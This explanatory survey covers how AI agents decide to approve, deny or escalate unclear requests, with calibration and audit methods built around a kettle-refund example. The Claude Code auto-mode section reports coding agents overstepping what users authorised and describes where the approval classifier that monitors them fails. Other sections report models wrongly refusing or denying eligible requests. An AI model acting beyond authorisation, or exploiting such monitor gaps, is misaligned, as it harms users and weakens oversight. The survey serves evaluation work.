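DRIP-R, a test of unclear return rules by Borkakoty and colleagues, contains 40 return requests that each depend on at least one ambiguous clause in Amazon's policy. Ten simulated customers make each request, which gives 400 scenarios. The agent talks to the customer and looks up the order, then gives a full, partial or gift-card refund, replaces the item, denies the request or escalates it to a person. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B.

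Overall, 34% of the conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a denial, 16% in escalation and 13% in a partial refund. All four models chose the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%.

Requiring four models to agree is a strict test when they have so many outcomes to choose from. On a sample of 98 scenarios, pairs of models from different developers agreed 26.7% of the time on average. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which share a developer, agreed less often, 21.1% of the time. The researchers also ran each model three times on the same sample.

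| Model | Agreement between two runs of the same model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |

A customer whom GPT-5 refuses might therefore do better by starting a new chat. But some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, which words its messages differently each time.

The test also exaggerates how often agents would disagree about ordinary returns. The researchers chose the 40 requests from a shortlist of 60, taking all 35 for which a model had given different outcomes in repeated runs and only five for which it hadn't. Some disagreements are also minor. A customer will care about a denial, but she may not care much whether she gets a replacement or a partial refund.

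The requests also seem unclear to people. For ten of them, expert annotators marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. Each request had 4.1 plausible outcomes on average, and the annotators disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. However, they didn't decide the cases themselves, so nobody knows whether human staff would be more consistent than the models.

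When the researchers reran 80 scenarios with added text that resolved each ambiguity, a model acting as judge rated the agents' policy adherence 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. Adding a rule that dictated the outcome worked less well, because it sometimes contradicted the agent's reasoning. These findings give some support for rewriting an unclear clause instead of giving the agent a list of outcomes, though the ratings don't show whether the models agreed with one another more often.

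### The agent's manner and the customer's

The researchers gave the agents five manners, from "direct" to "very helpful". In all four models, direct agents denied the most requests and very helpful agents the fewest. Depending on the model, refunds or escalations replaced the denials.

These instructions covered more than tone. They told the direct agent to decide strictly by the policy, and told the very helpful agent that it could bend small rules and favour customers in borderline cases. The result is therefore better evidence about instructions to be lenient than about politeness. Shops often mix the two as well, so a manager who asks for a "warm, customer-first" agent may think she is choosing only its tone when she is also lowering the approval threshold.

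The customer's personality mattered much less. Extraverted and anxious customers got slightly more favourable treatment, and agreeable ones slightly less. The strongest correlation, for anxiety, was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. With ten simulated customers, one or two unusual characters could have produced that correlation. Denial rates for women and men were almost identical, at 17.6% and 17.4%.

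### When models act and when they ask

An agent that isn't sure can also escalate a case instead of deciding it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight models had to be before they stopped escalating. Each model predicted a decision that people had already made, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan, and then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a figure for how accurate a simple prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases.

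That figure is an implicit threshold for acting, not for approving, because it does not distinguish wrong approvals from wrong denials. Under the escalation formula, an agent with a threshold of t behaves as if an error were 1/(1 − t) times as bad as an escalation.

| Model | Implicit threshold for acting | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
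| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the prompt gave its prediction a 100% chance of being right. The researchers fitted straight lines to uneven data, so the difference between 91% and 92% is not meaningful. The difference between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano is much harder to dismiss. At 80% confidence about a refund, GPT-5-mini would usually decide and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although they come from the same family and neither was told how serious an error would be.

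The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and compared each model's new escalation rate with its earlier ones. If a model escalated at the same rate as when the prompt stated 90% accuracy, they inferred that its implicit estimate of its own accuracy was 90%. By this indirect measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model and case-type combinations (66%).

A model can seem well calibrated on average while greatly misjudging its accuracy on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini rated its accuracy at 80% on average and was right 78% of the time, but it underrated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overrated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

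How often models escalate also depends on the subject of the decision. On moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of cases, and the stated accuracy made little difference. In DRIP-R, where every case depended on an unclear clause, a different set of models escalated only 16% of cases. This may be because a moral dilemma is easier to recognise as contested than a returns clause, which looks like routine business.

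### Telling a model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told two models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as an escalation, so the models should act only when they are at least 75% sure. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
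| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost ratio barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless the model was also allowed to reason. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model made better predictions but escalated less often. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios for each condition, so small differences between them are unreliable.

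Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the chance of error by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly across six cost ratios, and did equally well on film recommendations, which were not in its training.

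But when the prompt left out the probability the model needed, its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure mattered most, it got only 48–68% of decisions right.

An agent with an unclear returns clause is in much the same position. It can learn to apply a cost ratio perfectly, but no data table will give it the probability that the shop allows a test boil. If it invents a figure, such as 80%, its reasoning will look careful but may still lead to the wrong decision.

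### An approver in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran most commands. Its *auto mode* leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a separate model call that allows or blocks each action. The agent is in effect the applicant, and the policy consists of Anthropic's rules and the user's requests. The classifier makes a false denial when it blocks a harmless action and a false approval when it allows a dangerous one.

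Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets an agent read files and edit the project's own files without a check, because reading changes nothing and the edits are easy to review and reverse. For riskier actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks the action, the same model reconsiders and writes out its reasoning. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

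| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reconsideration | 0.4% | 17% |

Reconsideration can release a blocked action but never blocks a new one, so it can only reduce wrongful blocks and increase misses. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had blocked but only about 11% of the dangerous ones. On the bell-curve model, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the system became better at telling harmless actions from dangerous ones as well as more lenient. There were only 52 dangerous cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

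Whether reconsideration is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, reconsideration would prevent about 81,000 wrongful blocks but let through about 104 more dangerous actions. It would be worthwhile unless allowing a dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. Deleting a company's main database could easily be that bad, unlike deleting a scratch file.

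In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly allow the agent to run a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier can identify what the command does, so the ambiguity is in how much the instruction permits.

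In unclear cases, Anthropic presumes that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even so, the classifier often treated a loosely related remark, or a single earlier approval, as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse at catching overreach. When it saw only the agent's commands, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

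A returns agent can't ignore the customer in this way, because she may be the only person who knows what happened to the kettle. But her account can carry too much weight. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested models that approve or deny requests under 12 written policies in retail and insurance, university administration and banking. Although instructed to rely on verified facts, the models could still favour unverified claims that an applicant sent separately. A shop might reduce this risk by having one model list the verified facts and another decide from that list.

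### Making a wrongful block cheap

When auto mode blocks an action, the programming agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks the user. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to only one retry.

Small error rates add up over a long session. If 200 harmless actions need checking and 0.4% are wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 55%, assuming the errors are independent. If every block ended the session, most sessions of that length would end because of a wrongful block. With the quick filter alone, such a session would have 17 wrongful blocks on average, close to the limit of 20.

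The approval threshold should also be stricter when retries are cheap. If a missed danger costs $500 and a wrongful block that ends the session costs $20, the classifier should approve only actions that are at least 96.2% likely to be acceptable. If the wrongful block only leads to a retry that costs ten cents, the threshold rises to 99.98%.

A shop could use the same idea by replacing some refusals with requests for missing evidence, such as a photograph of the heating element. The customer would then lose a few minutes instead of $80. But retrying helps only if there is another way to get approval. If the agent has misread "unused condition", no photograph will change its answer, and the customer, unlike a programming agent, may give up. A limit on repeated refusals would send such cases to a person, but only if the customer retries often enough to reach it.

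### Auto mode and human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the classifier with people. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which part of their behaviour the study was measuring, and approving the command did no harm.

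The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode caught 800 that the testers missed, and missed six that they caught. People also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The comparison counts only false approvals, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Those weaknesses probably don't explain a gap this large. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study is weak evidence about who would do better when it is unclear what the user authorised.

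People may review better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject a plan for reasons other than safety, such as disliking its approach. Still, the difference suggests that a manager who rules once on the kettle clause will pay more attention than one who approves 300 refunds in an afternoon.

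Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

By November 2026, auto mode was the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

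### Evidence that models are too lenient

Auto mode became more lenient because its designers wanted fewer interruptions. Other models seem to approve too much without anyone having chosen it.

In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for the chatbots of eight invented organisations. For example, a carmaker's chatbot could explain the company's own cars but not discuss competitors. They then sent 5,920 queries to seven main models, none newer than August 2025. The models properly answered 97.5–99.8% of the plainly permitted queries but properly refused only 13–40% of the plainly prohibited ones.

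The scoring makes the second result look somewhat worse than it is. A response to a prohibited query passed only if the chatbot declined to give a substantive answer and broke no rule. If a customer asked for a comparison with a rival and the chatbot described only its own car, it would fail even though it said nothing forbidden. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

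Telling the models to immediately refuse prohibited queries had little effect, but using a small model to screen queries before they reached the chatbot had a large one, as GPT-5's results show.

| Query | GPT-5 alone: handled correctly | GPT-5 with screening: handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly permitted | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Permitted, but looks prohibited | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Plainly prohibited | 13.0% | 96.7% |
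| Prohibited, but looks permitted | 3.3% | 54.2% |

Screening clearly improved results on plain queries, but on difficult ones it mostly replaced false approvals with false denials. Without screening, GPT-5 answered 97% of the difficult permitted queries and failed to refuse 97% of the difficult prohibited ones. With screening, those figures fell to 37% and 46%. The system did not distinguish permitted from prohibited queries in either case, though the researchers had designed these queries to be misleading.

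Training is more promising. Choi and colleagues trained a model on seven of the organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telephone company. Its success rate on difficult prohibited queries rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on permitted ones. But all of these policies had a settled meaning, so the researchers had correct answers to train on.

Models that check other models' work can be lenient too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a model's overall accuracy can be high despite this weakness.

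Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected an unusually high share of the invalid comments (53.5%), but it seems to have been stricter rather than better at spotting mistakes. It also accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments, the lowest share of any model. Its d′ is about 1.1, almost the same as that of a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones.

Combining the judges' votes still let most of the invalid comments through. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected 19.2% of them, and letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9%. An operator that uses a lenient model to audit a lenient agent could therefore get a reassuring report even though the agent makes many false approvals.

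However, some models score more leniently than others. When Borkakoty and colleagues had three models score the same 320 returns conversations for policy adherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 2.6 out of 5 on average, while Mistral Medium 3.5 gave 4.63.

Customer service may also encourage agents to be lenient before they know the facts. In simulated complaints, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that agents often offered a goodwill gesture within the first two turns, before the customer had revealed most of the facts. Most models offered more for more serious complaints, so they could tell how serious a complaint was, but they committed to an offer too early. For a kettle refund, it might be enough to require the agent to collect the facts before it can make an offer.

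### Evidence that models are too strict

Other tests have found false denials. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave models eligibility rules with chains of exceptions, where an applicant who fails the standard route qualifies through an exemption. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly answered "ineligible" in all three runs of a case about a 59-year-old veteran, and did the same in most of the other cases about veterans' exemptions. Taking a majority vote over several runs wouldn't correct these errors, because the model makes the same mistake every time.

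These rules are complicated but not ambiguous, so the cases have right answers. GPT-5.4 got every case right in one set of scenarios and 96.6% right in a set about construction insurance, and later runs closed that gap. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, but it still matters to an operator that uses an older or cheaper model, because exceptions often exist for people the standard rule would treat unfairly.

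In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74–80% of insurance claims, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48–73%. All six did worst on medical claims. Kimi-K2.6, for example, was right on 86.8% of car claims and 69.9% of medical ones. An insurer therefore shouldn't rely on a test of car claims to judge whether an agent is ready to decide medical ones. These accuracy figures don't show whether the models leaned towards paying or refusing.

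### Bias towards doing nothing

An agent might also favour whichever option requires it to do less. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMIT the Action* with 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and a friend is ready to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the second, he will go ahead unless the driver stops him. If a model says the driver should not act in either version, the deer is left to suffer in the first and is killed in the second, so the model's answers are consistent only in favouring inaction.

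Across eight models, the share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% to 55%. In three families of open models, the larger model made this choice less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of inaction, at 6%, but it chose to intervene in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Among five other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured inaction in 18% of the dilemmas and intervention in 0.5%, while Grok 4.3 favoured inaction in 12% and intervention in 15%.

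The researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the models showed more of the bias on these. The eight models' average rate of inaction was 30% on this set but about 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas. The models also had to answer yes or no and could not ask somebody instead.

Changing the prompt could raise or lower average inaction. Asking the models to think step by step cut inaction from 30% to 14%, but raised intervention in both versions from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the same case with the default reversed raised inaction to 57%. Requiring them to state a moral principle before answering lowered average inaction to 21%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 49% to 90%.

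Nobody seems to have run the same test on refunds. If the bias towards inaction carries over, its effect will depend on how the shop has set up its system. If the agent must issue each refund itself, doing nothing denies the refund, so the bias would cause false denials. If refunds go out automatically after two days unless the agent stops them, the bias would cause false approvals.

### Does the lean belong to the model?

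Language-model agents do not seem to lean towards approval or denial in general. The same kinds of model let through prohibited queries, wrongly turn away applicants who qualify through an exemption, and either intervene or do nothing depending on the prompt. Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different models on different tasks, so the most useful results come from tests that keep the model the same.

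How often a model denies requests depends partly on how it is set up. Both steps of auto mode use the same model and almost the same prompt, but the quick filter alone blocks far more harmless actions than the full system does. In DRIP-R, each of the four models denied more requests when its instructions told it to be direct. Models also differ in their escalation thresholds when the task and prompt stay the same.

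An agent's tendency to approve or deny unclear cases therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the instructions together. A shop can't safely infer its returns agent's approval threshold from the developer's general tests, or from how the same model handles insurance claims. It also has reason to measure the threshold again after changing something as minor as the agent's tone.

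## Testing an agent's errors and thresholds

To know how its agent behaves, an operator has to test it on the kind of requests the operator receives. The operator should check whether the agent's probabilities are calibrated, whether the agent switches from denial to approval at the threshold the operator wants, and whether it makes too many false approvals or false denials. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table compares three agents on the 1,000 kettle requests, 900 of which qualify, when the threshold should be 0.25.

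| Agent | Calibrated? | Right switching point? | False denials | False approvals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every request a 90% chance | Yes | Yes | 0 | 100 | $8,000 |
| Estimates well, but approves only above 77% | Yes | No | 45 | 20 | $12,400 |
| States 10% when the true chance is 25%, and approves above a stated 10% | No | Yes, in effect | 5 | 53 | $5,440 |

The agent that gives every request a 90% chance of qualifying is calibrated, because 90% of the requests qualify. But it can't tell which ones, so it refunds them all. The agent with the wrong probabilities does best because its low cut-off makes up for its low estimates. Those estimates would cause trouble if the shop also used them for something else, such as deciding which requests to escalate.

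### Calibration error

To measure calibration, the shop takes requests whose right answers it knows and groups them by the probability that the agent stated. It then compares each group's average stated probability with the share that qualified. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (requests in group / all requests) × |stated − observed|

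| Average stated probability | Requests | Qualified | Observed share | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 |
| 90% | 250 | 225 | 90% | 0 |
| 98% | 600 | 585 | 97.5% | 0.5 |

The average error is low, at 0.05 × 20 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 2.3 points. But the agent refuses all 50 requests that it rates at 20%, even though 20 of them qualify. Those refusals cost $4,800, while approving all 50 would cost $2,400. The shop should check the error in the groups near its threshold as well as the average error.

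The average also depends on how the shop forms the groups, and small groups inflate it (Brom and Weigang, 2026, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*). If a perfectly calibrated agent rates ten requests at 50%, the gap in that group will still average about 12 points by chance alone.

A developer's general calibration figures are a poor substitute for the shop's own. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested "System One" models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, had a calibration error of 3.4 points on a set of content-moderation decisions and 29 points on a set of scientific search results.

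A shop can correct an agent's stated probabilities by mapping them to observed frequencies, but this doesn't make the agent better at telling requests apart. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested four small language models on sorting support tickets into queues. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket and sorted about 46% of them correctly. Correction changed every 100% to 48%, which cut the calibration error from 54 points to 2. But every ticket still had the same score, so the scores couldn't be used to identify the tickets the model had got wrong.

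### Finding the switching point

The simplest way to find where an agent changes its decision is to give it a series of cases that differ in one fact, such as how many days late a return is or how much the customer used the kettle. The tester runs each case many times, each time in a new conversation, and asks the operator to rule on the same series. The results might look like this for a clean kettle that a customer returns in its box after ten days.

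| Times boiled | Manager's ruling | Agent's approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve | 20 |
| 1 | Approve | 18 |
| 2 | Deny | 15 |
| 3 | Deny | 11 |
| 5 | Deny | 4 |
| 10 | Deny | 0 |

The manager switches after one boil and the agent switches somewhere between three and five, so the agent is more lenient, but the series doesn't show why. The agent may read "unused condition" more loosely, or it may read the clause as she does but put more weight on avoiding a false denial.

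The tester can isolate the weighting by asking the agent the same kind of question as a manager, with the meaning of the clause settled, and varying how many customers in 100 qualify. If the agent starts approving at 60 in 100 instead of 25, it treats a wrong refund as 1.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal, when the shop considers it a third as bad.

Real requests don't come with odds, but the tester can still infer the agent's threshold from its decisions and stated probabilities, as with the shop's clerks. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* asked for decisions and probabilities in separate conversations so that neither would influence the other. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, because the method compares the agent's decisions with its own probabilities.

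ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had sent only 48% of emergency cases to emergency care, which prompted the study. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, was very good at ranking patients by urgency. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, without adding unnecessary visits. The service's threshold therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the problem. A test that counted only missed emergencies might have led the developer to look for a model with more medical knowledge.

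The tester should also change the stated costs and check that the switching point moves. In the emergency study, GPT-5.4 followed most stated cost ratios closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. Smaller models can fail this test completely. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A shop that added a sentence about caution and saw refusals rise could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent was following the cost ratio.

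Moon also suggests a check that needs no answer key. If an agent declines a question at a low threshold, it shouldn't answer the same question at a higher one. Without the added line, one model broke this rule on up to 40% of questions. For refunds, the tester can count the requests that an agent refuses at a stated threshold of 0.25 and approves at 0.75.

Some agents may have no threshold. In a bargaining game, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave 12 models a fixed series of offers that they could reject for a guaranteed payment. Only one model set its threshold at the level the payment implied. Another accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40. An average acceptance rate would not have shown whether a model had a badly placed threshold or none.

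### Details that should not matter

An agent's switching point should stay the same when the tester changes the wording of a request, the customer's persistence or the customer's name. Close calls are the best cases for testing this, because even a biased agent will probably approve a clear case, such as a refund for a sealed kettle. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selected requests that a model approved between 25% and 75% of the time, then wrote near-copies that changed only the facts that decided the case. Finding close calls takes many runs. It chose 65 requests based on four decisions each, but only 24 stayed in that range over 34 further decisions.

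To test whether wording affects an agent's decisions, the tester should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) set a limit of 10 percentage points between two wordings and required the gap's whole 95% confidence interval to fall within it. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a test is too small to detect one. If an agent approves about half of the close calls, the tester needs roughly 200 runs of each wording to meet this standard, even if the observed gap is zero.

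To test whether a customer's persistence causes false approvals, an evaluator needs a comparison case in which the customer doesn't persist. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) includes an airline customer who politely asks for compensation after a cancellation. The airline owes compensation only if it gave less than 72 hours' notice, and it had given 119. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, including 23 of the 31 in which their set-up contained the rule. All 27 payments came in the agent's first reply, so repeated requests can't have caused them.

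Pairs of near-identical cases can also show that an agent passed by luck. In another part of the same test, agents handled one ticket correctly 49 times and failed its near-copy every time, usually by issuing the same credit for both. If the tester had used only the first ticket, the agents would have seemed to have checked the facts.

A test that records only "approve" or "deny" can miss errors that agents make when a customer gives up too easily. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 132 customer-service cases with a neutral customer and eight other personalities. Averaged over 14 models, the share of wrong decisions was 8.3% for the neutral customer and between 7.7% and 11.5% for the others. But some refusals also required the agent to take a phone number and notify a manager. Agents completed these cases 48% of the time when the customer gave up early, compared with 72%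 when the customer was neutral.

To test for bias, the shop can submit the same request under different names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical priority, in which the applicant's name signalled race and sex. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. To check their method, they also added artificial biases to some of the data. The method recovered a large bias well but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero, so it may also have missed small real biases.

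The models ranked applications equally every time when only the names differed, but they also identified the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked what it was for. The researchers therefore also mixed the names among applications of varying quality. A shop should similarly spread its test requests among ordinary ones and submit them in the format its agent normally receives. It might also vary how customers write, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models can discriminate on the basis of dialect alone.

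### Refused requests and missing outcomes

These tests use invented or controlled cases. Real requests are harder to learn from. The shop can inspect a kettle it takes back, but it seldom learns whether a request it refused qualified. A bank that declines a payment is in the same position. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It resembles verification bias in medicine, where only selected patients get the definitive test, so doctors misjudge the accuracy of the earlier test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea of verification bias to a 1983 paper.

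Lenders have the same difficulty because they can observe repayment only by the applicants they approve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing a credit algorithm only on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how accurate and fair it is for all applicants. Appeals don't correct this, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused.

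*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only after approval. An investigator could still check the condition of a refused kettle, but no investigation can establish whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, because there is no repayment record. The best available substitute may be an expert's guess, which *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses for patients whose recovery nobody could observe.

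De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when outcomes are known only for approved cases, even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. These corrections typically give extra weight to approved cases that resemble the refused ones. If an agent refuses every kettle with a water mark, there are no similar approved cases to weight.

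If the shop assigns requests at random to a strict agent and a lenient one, it can learn a little from the lenient agent's approvals about the requests that the strict agent would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but warns that exact answers require very strong assumptions. The shop also learns nothing this way about requests that both agents refuse.

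### Audits, random approvals and planted cases

An operator can get the missing information in three main ways.

| Method | What the operator learns | Main cost | Ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided audit | How many real approvals and denials were wrong | Investigators' time | Intrudes on applicants, and the operator should pay those it finds it wrongly refused |
| Approving a random share of would-be denials | What happens after approval, including outcomes that no audit can reconstruct | Undeserved approvals | Chance decides who benefits, and some approvals could harm other people |
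| Planted test cases | Whether the agent gets a known answer right | Writing cases and agreeing on answers | Few for applicants, but staff may spend time on fictitious customers |

A *two-sided audit* reviews random samples of approvals and denials, as US unemployment insurance does. The operator should draw the two samples separately, because a single random sample of 400 of the original agent's decisions would include only about 50 denials.

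The shop then has to scale up the results. Suppose the agent approves 8,750 of 10,000 requests and denies 1,250. Auditors check 200 of each and find 5 wrong approvals (2.5%) and 72 wrong denials (36%). That implies about 219 false approvals and 450 false denials in total, so the agent denies about 5% of qualifying requests and approves about 21% of those that don't qualify. The 21% is very uncertain because it rests on five errors. The true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 39%, even counting only the uncertainty about approvals. Checking more of the approvals that the agent was least sure of would help narrow that range, as long as the shop weights them by how common such approvals are.

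Approving some refused requests at random can be inexpensive. Suppose the same agent would refuse 2,500 of 20,000 requests, and the shop approves 100 of those at random. If 36 qualify, the shop loses 64 × $80 = $5,120 on undeserved refunds but avoids 36 × $240 = $8,640 of harm from wrong refusals. The harm avoided exceeds the loss because this agent is too strict. The same experiment with payroll files would cause $57,600 of harm and avoid only $3,600, so the firm should use an audit instead.

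Approving applicants at random leaves none of them worse off than the agent's own decision would have. Refusing a random share of qualifying applicants would leave them worse off, and the shop doesn't need to do it because it can inspect what it approves. The shop should still limit the number of random approvals and keep applicants from learning how to exploit them.

Planted cases are the easiest way to test rare or dangerous requests, such as an attempt to open a payroll file with a stolen password. The tester can write as many as she likes and block any action the agent approves before it takes effect. But she chooses how hard the cases are, so a 20% error rate on planted cases doesn't mean 20% of real decisions are wrong.

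### How many cases to check

If auditors find no errors in a random sample of n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. An agent with no errors in 300 sampled cases could therefore still have an error rate of nearly 1%. Using a closely related formula, Brom and Weigang calculate that a system needs at least 58 error-free cases to support a promise of 95% accuracy, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%.

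Small samples leave a wide range of possible error rates. Auto mode missed 9 of 52 cases, so its true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In Gupta's study, one language model had high enough confidence to route only 19 of 1,000 tickets. It routed all 19 correctly, but its true accuracy on such tickets could be as low as 82.4%.

The operator also has to distinguish the share of approvals that are wrong from the share of non-qualifying requests that are approved. Suppose auditors check 300 approvals and find no errors, so that at most about 1% of approvals are wrong. If the agent approves 875 of 1,000 requests, nearly nine of those approvals could still be false. If only 100 of the 1,000 requests don't qualify, the agent could be approving almost 9% of them.

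The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but requests that depend on the same clause are not. Three hundred correct decisions about test-boiled kettles show that the agent handles the clause covering them well, but they are little evidence of how it reads the rule on damaged boxes. An operator testing how its agent interprets the policy should count how many clauses the test covers as well as how many cases.

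### Right answers to unclear questions

When a clause is unclear, rulings from the operator are the best substitute for a right answer. The manager could rule on 60 unclear cases, with time to think and the rest of the policy in front of her. The shop would use 40 to instruct the agent and keep 20 back for the test. If the agent has seen all 60, a high score may only mean it can copy them. The shop should choose the 20 from different clauses and include some whose wording doesn't resemble any of the 40.

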